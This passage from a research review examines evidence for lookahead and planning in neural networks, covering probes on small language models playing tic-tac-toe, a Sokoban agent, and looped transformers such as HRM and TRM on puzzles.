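The autoencoder might have missed strategic features because Nagar and Tan trained it on ordinary web text, which may contain too little about forks for it to learn a feature for them. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) makes a similar point about code and cooking, saying that a lack of suitable features does not imply that a model cannot plan. Davis and colleagues found that even autoencoders trained on chess games worked badly. Edits based on them did little better than the 41% achieved with no edit.

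This objection has limited force because Nagar and Tan also trained probes directly on the activations. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, linear probes scored 1.00 for the turn and the stage of the game but only 0.69 for the strategic situation. Nonlinear probes raised the score for the strategic situation to about 0.75. The activations therefore contain some strategic information, but not much, and the scores were almost the same before and after training.

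Over the same training, this model's share of best moves rose from 8% to 76%, even though strategy became no easier to extract. Part of the improvement probably came from learning to make legal moves. Before training, the model succeeded only 12% of the time when all it had to produce was a legal move, and the answer format was unusual, with the numbers 1 to 9 for X's moves and 10 to 18 for O's. But the trained model also beat a random legal player by 24 points on positions with many moves available, so it must have learned something about choosing among legal moves.

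The probes may have missed this because Nagar and Tan read the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model wrote any reasoning. They acknowledge that their measurements exclude anything the model computes while it writes.

Some of the written reasoning does look ahead, though not reliably. In one example, it is O's turn here:

```
 O | O | X
---+---+---
 X | X | 6
---+---+---
 7 | O | X
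```

The model wrote that O should play 6 to force a win, because X would then have to block in the centre. But X already holds the centre. Nagar and Tan note that the chosen move is optimal, but every move is optimal here, because X threatens to win at both 6 and 7 and O can block only one of them. The trace has the form of lookahead, with a move, a reply and a conclusion, but it starts from the wrong board, and the quality of the move doesn't show whether the model used the trace to choose it.

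The mismatched moves on mirrored boards are weak evidence against search as well. They show that the model doesn't treat the two boards as the same problem, but a player who searches doesn't need to. On positions with one best move, Qwen2.5-1.5B finds it about 62% of the time. A player with that accuracy who searched each board separately and made unrelated mistakes would choose matching moves on roughly 40% of such pairs, while the model did so on about 60%.

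Nagar and Tan also used activation patching on 100 pairs of boards that differed only in the position of one opposing mark and had different best moves. Replacing the activations at the answer position in layer 25 of 28 made the model choose the other board's best move in 66 cases, compared with 10 without patching. The same replacement in layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect. This shows where the decision is represented but not how the model reached it, because activations so close to the output may already contain the finished choice.

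None of the probes looked for a future move, such as the opponent's best reply. The study therefore supports the narrow conclusion that these small models represent little about the strategic situation before they start to write, and that this training doesn't change that. It is weaker evidence about larger models, since planning increased with size in Hanna and Ameisen's tests. Hanna and Ameisen also suggest that teacher forcing does little to encourage planning, because it hides the consequences of a model's own earlier mistakes. Models trained by reinforcement learning on their own output have to continue from their earlier choices. Nagar and Tan did use reinforcement learning, but they trained their models on one move at a time, so a bad move never led to a worse position later in the same game.

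### Looking for future moves in large general models

Nobody seems to have published a search for future game moves in the activations of a large general language model. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* applies a similar method to a model's written reasoning, using probes to predict up to eight tokens ahead. For the next two tokens, the probes' top five predictions included the right one more than half the time. They did well further ahead only on tasks whose reasoning follows a regular pattern, where a probe's success doesn't necessarily indicate planning.

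The closest work on games, *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues, 2026), fine-tuned a general image-editing model on three million chess puzzles. The model receives a picture of the board and marks one move on it. It found the right move in 56% of 10,000 new puzzles, compared with 19% for copying the move from the most similar training position.

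In one puzzle, the model chose a rook sacrifice that forces checkmate in three. Razlighi and colleagues removed the other pieces one at a time and measured how far the model's confidence in the move fell. The choice depended on the queen, which delivers the later checks, and on a bishop and a pawn that cover the king's escape squares. These pieces matter because of what happens after the sacrifice, but a model that had only learned to recognize a pattern of queen, bishop and pawn around a king would depend on them too. Jenner and colleagues' patching experiments on Leela were more specific because they targeted the square where a later move would land, often while it was still empty.

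The image model normally generates its picture in 20 steps, running the network once per step. Reading the move from the picture after the first step raised accuracy from 56% to 62.5%. The picture then shows several candidate moves as overlapping marks, and the later steps sometimes leave one that is not the strongest, much as further computation in Leela can replace a good move with a worse one.

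## Networks that reuse their layers to compute for longer

An ordinary transformer runs each of its layers once for every token, so it can compute for longer only by writing more text. Some networks instead run the same layers many times before they answer. If transformers fail to look ahead because they run too few successive steps, these networks should do better on problems that require lookahead.

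### A Sokoban agent that plans

The most closely studied example is an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined the agent in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. It had learned the game by reinforcement learning, with no search program and no built-in model of what its moves would do. Its network has three convolutional layers with memory and is not a transformer. The layers pass information between neighbouring squares, and the network runs all three of them three times before each move.

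In each layer, the network stores 32 numbers for every square. Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict two things from these numbers: the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Either prediction can be "never". These probes did far better than probes given only the board. When drawn as arrows, the predictions mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

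Bush and colleagues tested whether the agent acts on these plans by building levels with a short route, which it normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares along the short route, and a vector for stepping onto the long route at that route's first square. The agent then took the long route in 90% to 99% of levels, depending on the layer they changed, compared with 28% to 34% for random vectors. Similar changes made it push a box the long way in 56% to 81% of levels, compared with 4% to 32% for random vectors. The agent therefore has lookahead in the sense used here, since it represents future moves and its present moves depend on them.

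Extra time improved the agent's plans. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, its network ran another 15 times, and the probes predicted its later behaviour more and more accurately. During training, the agent began to solve more levels when given extra time at about the point where the probes began to work.

In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, routes grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. The agent sometimes drops a blocked route for a longer one or sends a box to a different target. Bush and colleagues compare this to a parallel search from both ends. This evidence comes from selected examples, so it is weaker than the evidence that the agent follows its plans. Searching from both ends also suits Sokoban unusually well because the targets are visible from the start, whereas a tic-tac-toe player doesn't know which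 final board the opponent will allow.

Planning of this kind may not require reusing layers. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban agent with an ordinary convolutional network, which runs each layer once.

### Counting the layers in a looped transformer

A transformer can reuse its layers too. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, study looped transformers, which feed the output of the last layer back into the first:

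$$h^{(r+1)}=f_\theta\big(h^{(r)}\big),\qquad r=0,\dots,R-1.$$

Here $h^{(0)}$ contains the vectors for the input tokens, $f_\theta$ is a stack of $L$ layers, and $R$ is the number of loops. The input passes through $D=L\times R$ layers. Four layers looped eight times give 32 effective layers, more than the 26 in Gemma 3 1B, but the network stores weights for only four.

Looping adds serial depth because each loop starts from the result of the one before. The theorems about fixed-depth networks don't apply to a network that can add loops as problems get larger. The network outputs no text between loops, so all the added depth is opaque.

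Looping also lets a network learn an operation once and use it at several depths, whereas an ordinary transformer has to learn the operation separately at each depth, in different weights. So if a looped network beats an ordinary one, the reason may be the reuse of weights rather than the extra depth.

### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, introduced a looped network, HRM for short, that attracted attention for solving hard puzzles with only 27 million parameters. It consists of two small transformers, which the researchers call the low-level and high-level modules. Each keeps a state, $z_L$ or $z_H$, with one vector per square of the puzzle. Writing $x$ for the puzzle itself, the updates are

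$$z_L\leftarrow f_L(z_L,z_H,x)\quad\text{several times, then}\quad z_H\leftarrow f_H(z_H,z_L)\quad\text{once.}$$

The low-level module is meant to work out details while the high-level module updates a more abstract plan more slowly. In the main experiments, the low-level state changes twice for each high-level change, and this cycle happens twice. That makes six runs of a four-layer module, or 24 layers, which the researchers call a segment. The network can run 16 segments, or 384 effective layers. It then outputs the whole solution at once, so unlike a language model it is not autoregressive.

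In training, the network produces an answer after every segment. The training program compares this answer with the correct one, adjusts the weights and starts the next segment from the network's current state. This teaches the network to improve whatever answer it has so far. To save memory, the program sends the error signal back only through the last update of each module.

HRM also learns when to stop. A small extra output estimates the value of stopping now and the value of continuing, where stopping earns a reward of 1 if the current answer is correct. The network stops once the estimated value of stopping is higher, though during training it sometimes has to run longer.

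The main tests were three kinds of puzzle. Sudoku-Extreme contains very hard Sudokus, on which a good solving program must undo 22 guesses on average. In Maze-Hard, the solver has to find the shortest route through a 30-by-30 maze, and that route is always more than 110 steps long. In ARC-AGI-1, the solver has to infer a rule from two or three pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. The table also includes a smaller successor, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM).

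| Network | Parameters | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard | ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, one pass | 27 million | 0.0% | 0.0% | 21.0% |
| HRM | 27 million | 55.0% | 74.5% | 40.3% |
| TRM with attention | 7 million | 74.7% | 85.3% | 44.6% |
| TRM without attention | 5–19 million | 87.4% | 0.0% | 29.6% |

All of these networks trained on about 1,000 examples per task, although the Sudoku set included 1,000 shuffled versions of each puzzle. Wang and colleagues also report nearly perfect Sudoku results from a training set of 3.8 million puzzles. With that much data, the one-pass transformer reached 16.9%. Adding layers to it helped at first, but accuracy levelled off far below HRM's.

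### What happens between the loops

Success at Sudoku isn't direct evidence of lookahead, because the network fills in a grid and doesn't choose a move, though it could still be searching. Wang and colleagues decoded a draft answer after every update. In mazes, the early drafts contained several possible paths, and the blocked ones disappeared from later drafts. In Sudoku, the network filled in numbers and changed them after conflicts arose, which the researchers compare to depth-first search. They call this analysis preliminary, and they did not test whether the network depends on these apparent alternatives.

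Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, tested HRM's activations more directly. In Sudoku, the high-level state holds most of the draft solution. Freezing it from the second segment on lowered the share of correct squares by 9.1 percentage points, while freezing the low-level state had almost no effect. Linear probes detected facts such as broken Sudoku rules with about 90% accuracy, but removing the directions they used did no more damage than removing random ones. In the Sokoban agent, by contrast, altering the directions that the probes had found changed the agent's behavior.

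Rodrigues and Kang conclude that HRM repeatedly improves a draft while taking the rules into account. They summarise a less flattering paper, Ren and Liu's *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026), as treating HRM as a structured guesser. Ren and Liu raised HRM's Sudoku accuracy from 54.5% to 96.9% by combining several methods, including voting among several attempts. The size of the gain suggests that a single run often settles on a wrong answer that another run would avoid, instead of backtracking as a systematic search would.

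### A smaller network with more loops

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) simplified HRM into TRM, which uses one two-layer network for both updates. Its two states are easier to interpret, since $y$ is the current answer and $z$ is working memory. The network updates $z$ six times from the puzzle, the answer and the memory, then updates $y$ once from the answer and the memory. It runs this cycle three times per segment, which makes 21 runs of two layers, or 42 effective layers per segment and 672 over 16 segments.

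TRM's training differs from HRM's mainly in sending the error signal back through the whole last cycle, which raised accuracy on Sudoku from 56.5% to 87.4%. Its stopping rule is also simpler. One output estimates the probability that the current answer is correct, and training moves on to another puzzle when that probability exceeds one half. According to Jolicoeur-Martineau, both HRM and TRM use their stopping rules only in training and run all 16 segments in tests.

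More computation helped only up to a point. On Sudoku, TRM scored 81.9% with 20 effective layers per segment, 87.4% with 42 and 85.8% with 84. HRM's accuracy peaked at a little over 60% and fell to 57.5% at 168 layers. Doubling the number of separate layers in TRM while halving the memory updates kept the depth about the same, but accuracy fell to 79.5%. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that looping works better than a larger network because it reduces overfitting, but says no theory supports this yet. If so, much of the benefit comes from having few weights, particularly with only 1,000 training puzzles.

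### Whether the hierarchy matters

In August 2025, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI benchmark, published *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. HRM scored 32% on ARC Prize's unpublished ARC-AGI-1 tasks. ARC Prize also replaced HRM's two modules with an ordinary transformer of similar size, kept the outer loop of segments, and found little difference. Jolicoeur-Martineau quotes 35.7% without the hierarchy and 39.0% with it. Training with repeated segments mattered much more, raising accuracy from 19% to 39%. ARC Prize found that the outer loop helped especially during training, so part of the gain probably comes from better-trained weights and not from computing for longer on the test puzzle.

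Later studies mostly agree. In Rodrigues and Kang's Sudoku tests, a looped transformer with a single state solved slightly more puzzles than HRM, while a one-pass transformer left more than 30 squares wrong. Miyanishi and Morimura (2026), in *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*, tested the idea that the high-level state does the global planning. They disturbed the activations at one square and measured how far the change spread. In both HRM and TRM, changes to the high-level state spread no farther from the disturbed square than changes to the low-level state. Information spread across the board over many cycles, which doesn't fit a division into a global planner and a local worker.

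But when Jolicoeur-Martineau merged TRM's two states into one, Sudoku accuracy fell from 87.4% to 71.9%. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) describes a single-state design that avoids this loss. Some channels of the state change quickly and others slowly, and the network reads its answer only from the slow ones. This design reached 91.2% on Sudoku-Extreme and 50.0% on ARC-AGI-1. When every channel changed at the same moderate speed, the Sudoku score was 81.9%. So a network doesn't need separate modules for planning and detail, but a mixture of fast and slow memory does seem to help. Glass and colleagues attribute the benefit partly to less overfitting.

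### The comparison with language models

Wang and colleagues compared HRM with three language models from early 2025: DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 and o3-mini. All three scored 0% on Sudoku-Extreme and Maze-Hard, even with written reasoning. The comparison is uneven, because HRM trained repeatedly on those exact kinds of puzzle, in a format with one token per square. The language models had no such training and had to handle the puzzles as text. The result therefore does not by itself show that looping works better than written reasoning.

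For ARC-AGI, HRM's training data also included the worked examples from the test tasks, though not the answers it had to produce. At test time, it attempted 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle and submitted the two most common answers. Each task also has its own learned token, so HRM needs more training for a new task, whereas a language model can attempt one from a prompt alone. Even so, both small networks scored well below the 66.7% that Jolicoeur-Martineau lists for Grok 4.

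The one-pass transformer in the table is a fairer comparison because it was trained on the same data as HRM and has the same number of parameters. It scored zero on Sudoku and mazes, which shows that the looped design and its training made a large difference on these tasks. These scores aren't evidence about what a much larger transformer could do after learning from millions of games.

### Running for longer than in training

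Looping would help most if a network could solve deeper problems than it had trained on just by running for longer. Kohli and colleagues tested this with made-up facts. Each question gives a starting entity and a chain of relations, as in "the employer of the spouse of the teacher of A". The network has to name the entity at the end of the chain without writing out the steps.

The first test used two-step questions built from facts that had never appeared in any combined question during training. A transformer with eight ordinary layers got none of these right, however long it trained. A transformer with four layers looped twice, which has the same depth, learned to answer them. The likely reason is that an ordinary transformer may store a fact only in its early layers, where it is no longer available for the second step. A looped network goes through those layers again in its second loop.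 Looping would therefore address one possible cause of the failures that Balesni and colleagues found when language models had to combine two invented facts.

Kohli and colleagues trained networks on longer chains, using questions of up to 12 steps. With the usual number of loops, the networks failed on questions longer than that. When run with more loops, a network trained with eight loops could answer questions of up to 19 steps, and one trained with six could answer questions of up to 14. A network trained with a random number of loops, from two to eight, could also answer questions of up to 19 steps.

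Adding still more loops eventually made the answers worse, an effect researchers call overthinking. The gap between the network's score for the right answer and its score for the closest wrong one rose to a peak and then shrank. The peak was lower on harder questions, so a smaller decline could make the answer wrong.

*Beyond the Training Horizon* (Liang, Jin and Pan, 2026) examines how such networks handle chains longer than those they were trained on, and why they eventually fail. Liang and colleagues trained two types of looped transformer on chains of up to 11 steps. One type keeps the current entity at the answer position and takes in the next relation at each loop. In the other, which follows Kohli and colleagues' design, the current entity moves along the sequence, usually by one or two positions per loop. When the researchers swapped in an entity from a different question, later steps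 often continued from the new entity, even beyond the training length, which shows that both types reuse a learned step.

The failures on very long chains come from gradual deterioration. On 29-step questions, the second type's confidence in the right entity fell from 98% at step 5 to 71% at step 16. Once a step goes wrong, neither type reliably corrects it. If each step has a probability $h$ of being the first to fail, the probability of completing $K$ steps is

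$$S_K=(1-h)^K.$$

With $h=5\%$, a 20-step chain succeeds only 36% of the time. If $h$ rises along the chain, success can fall off faster still.

Liang and colleagues also found that an entity can remain readable even when the network can no longer use it. After extra loops, one entity was still the top decoded answer 97% of the time, but the network's score for the next step had fallen from 0.65 to 0.04. Adding a single vector to the activations raised the score to 0.70. Similarly, a probe might find a future move that a game-playing network can no longer use.

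A network can also answer long questions without following every step. One task was to multiply a running value by a series of numbers, adding 1 after each multiplication and keeping only the remainder after division by 50. If the next multiplier is 10, running values of 3 and 8 both give 31, so a network that has access to the next multiplier doesn't need to distinguish them. The looped networks often gave correct final answers on tasks like this, although the researchers could not recover most of the intermediate values. On tasks where every distinction affects the answer, successful networks of the first type represented the steps much more completely.

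On puzzles no harder than those in the training set, extra loops can help simply by giving the network more time to finish. Glass and colleagues' network solved 85.1% of the Sudokus after 8 segments, 91.2% after 16 and 96.7% after 64, although it was trained with at most 16. Wang and colleagues also found that extra time helped HRM with Sudoku but hardly at all with ARC-AGI, where they think most solutions need only a few transformations.

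### Looped language models

Some language models use loops too. The Ouro models, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, learned from ordinary text with a stack of layers that runs up to four times per token. An extra output, called a gate, gives a probability $e_t$ of stopping after loop $t$ if the model hasn't stopped already. The overall probability of stopping there is

$$q_t=e_t\prod_{j<t}(1-e_j).$$

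For example, if the gate gives a stopping probability of 20% after the first loop and 50% after the second, the model stops after the second loop with probability $0.8\times0.5=40\%$.

In *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026) compared Ouro's gates with simple rules, such as stopping when the model is confident enough in its answer. The gates were competitive but not always best. In small networks they trained on arithmetic, simple rules often matched or beat learned gates. They attribute this to training, in which $q_t$ also sets how much each loop's errors count, so learning when to stop interferes with learning what to compute.

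The tests of Ouro used multiple-choice questions about general knowledge and common sense. They show that looping works in a language model trained on ordinary text, but not whether it helps such a model look ahead in a game.

### Looped Actor

The closest test on game-like tasks is *Looped Actor* (Rusch, Seyde and colleagues, 2026), which used reinforcement learning to train a one-block transformer with half a million parameters to choose moves. The network runs this block up to 16 times and stops when another loop barely changes its move probabilities. The tasks included Sokoban levels and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides vehicles around a small board to let one car out.

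Two comparisons by Rusch and colleagues help separate the effects of depth and reuse. In Sokoban, a network that ran the same block only once learned almost nothing, and versions with a fixed four or eight loops did substantially worse than one with 16, which suggests that depth matters. Reuse also helped, because a network with 16 separate blocks had only about half the looped network's success rate, despite having the same maximum depth and 16 times as many parameters. On 20 robot-arm tasks, which mostly need less planning, the two deep networks performed about equally, at 69.7% for the looped one and 68.5% for the other.

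The researchers then trained probes to predict pushes from the best solution to each Sokoban level. The table gives the probes' accuracy.

| Push to predict | From the board alone | After 1 loop | After 16 loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next | 27% | 50% | 75% |
| Fourth | – | 30% | 45% |
| Sixteenth | 16% | 27% | 30% |

Looping mostly improved the network's information about the next few pushes. Information about distant pushes was sparse and improved little. In levels that the network solved, it used about six loops with one push left and more than ten with 19 left. In levels it failed, the number of loops had no clear relation to the number of pushes left.

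These results suggest planning, but less strongly than those from Bush and colleagues' agent. Rusch and colleagues did not test whether changing the pushes represented in the network would change its moves. The best next push is also related to the best fourth push, so a network that has worked out only a good next push may still contain clues about the fourth.

### Extra depth and the lost games

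On several puzzles that seem to require search, networks did better when they ran the same layers more times. This supports the idea that having too few successive steps can limit what a network solves, but it doesn't show that this limit caused the losses at tic-tac-toe.

None of these puzzles has an opponent, so finding a single good route is enough to solve them. A looped network might learn minimax by working back one ply per loop, but none of these studies tests that. Extra loops seem more likely to matter in Connect Four, whose game tree is far too large to search exactly in one pass.

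Tic-tac-toe requires far fewer successive steps, since even a network of two or three layers can store the right move for every position. GPT-5 nano also kept making mistakes while it reasoned at length in writing. Each token it writes adds more steps, so a lack of steps probably doesn't explain its losses.
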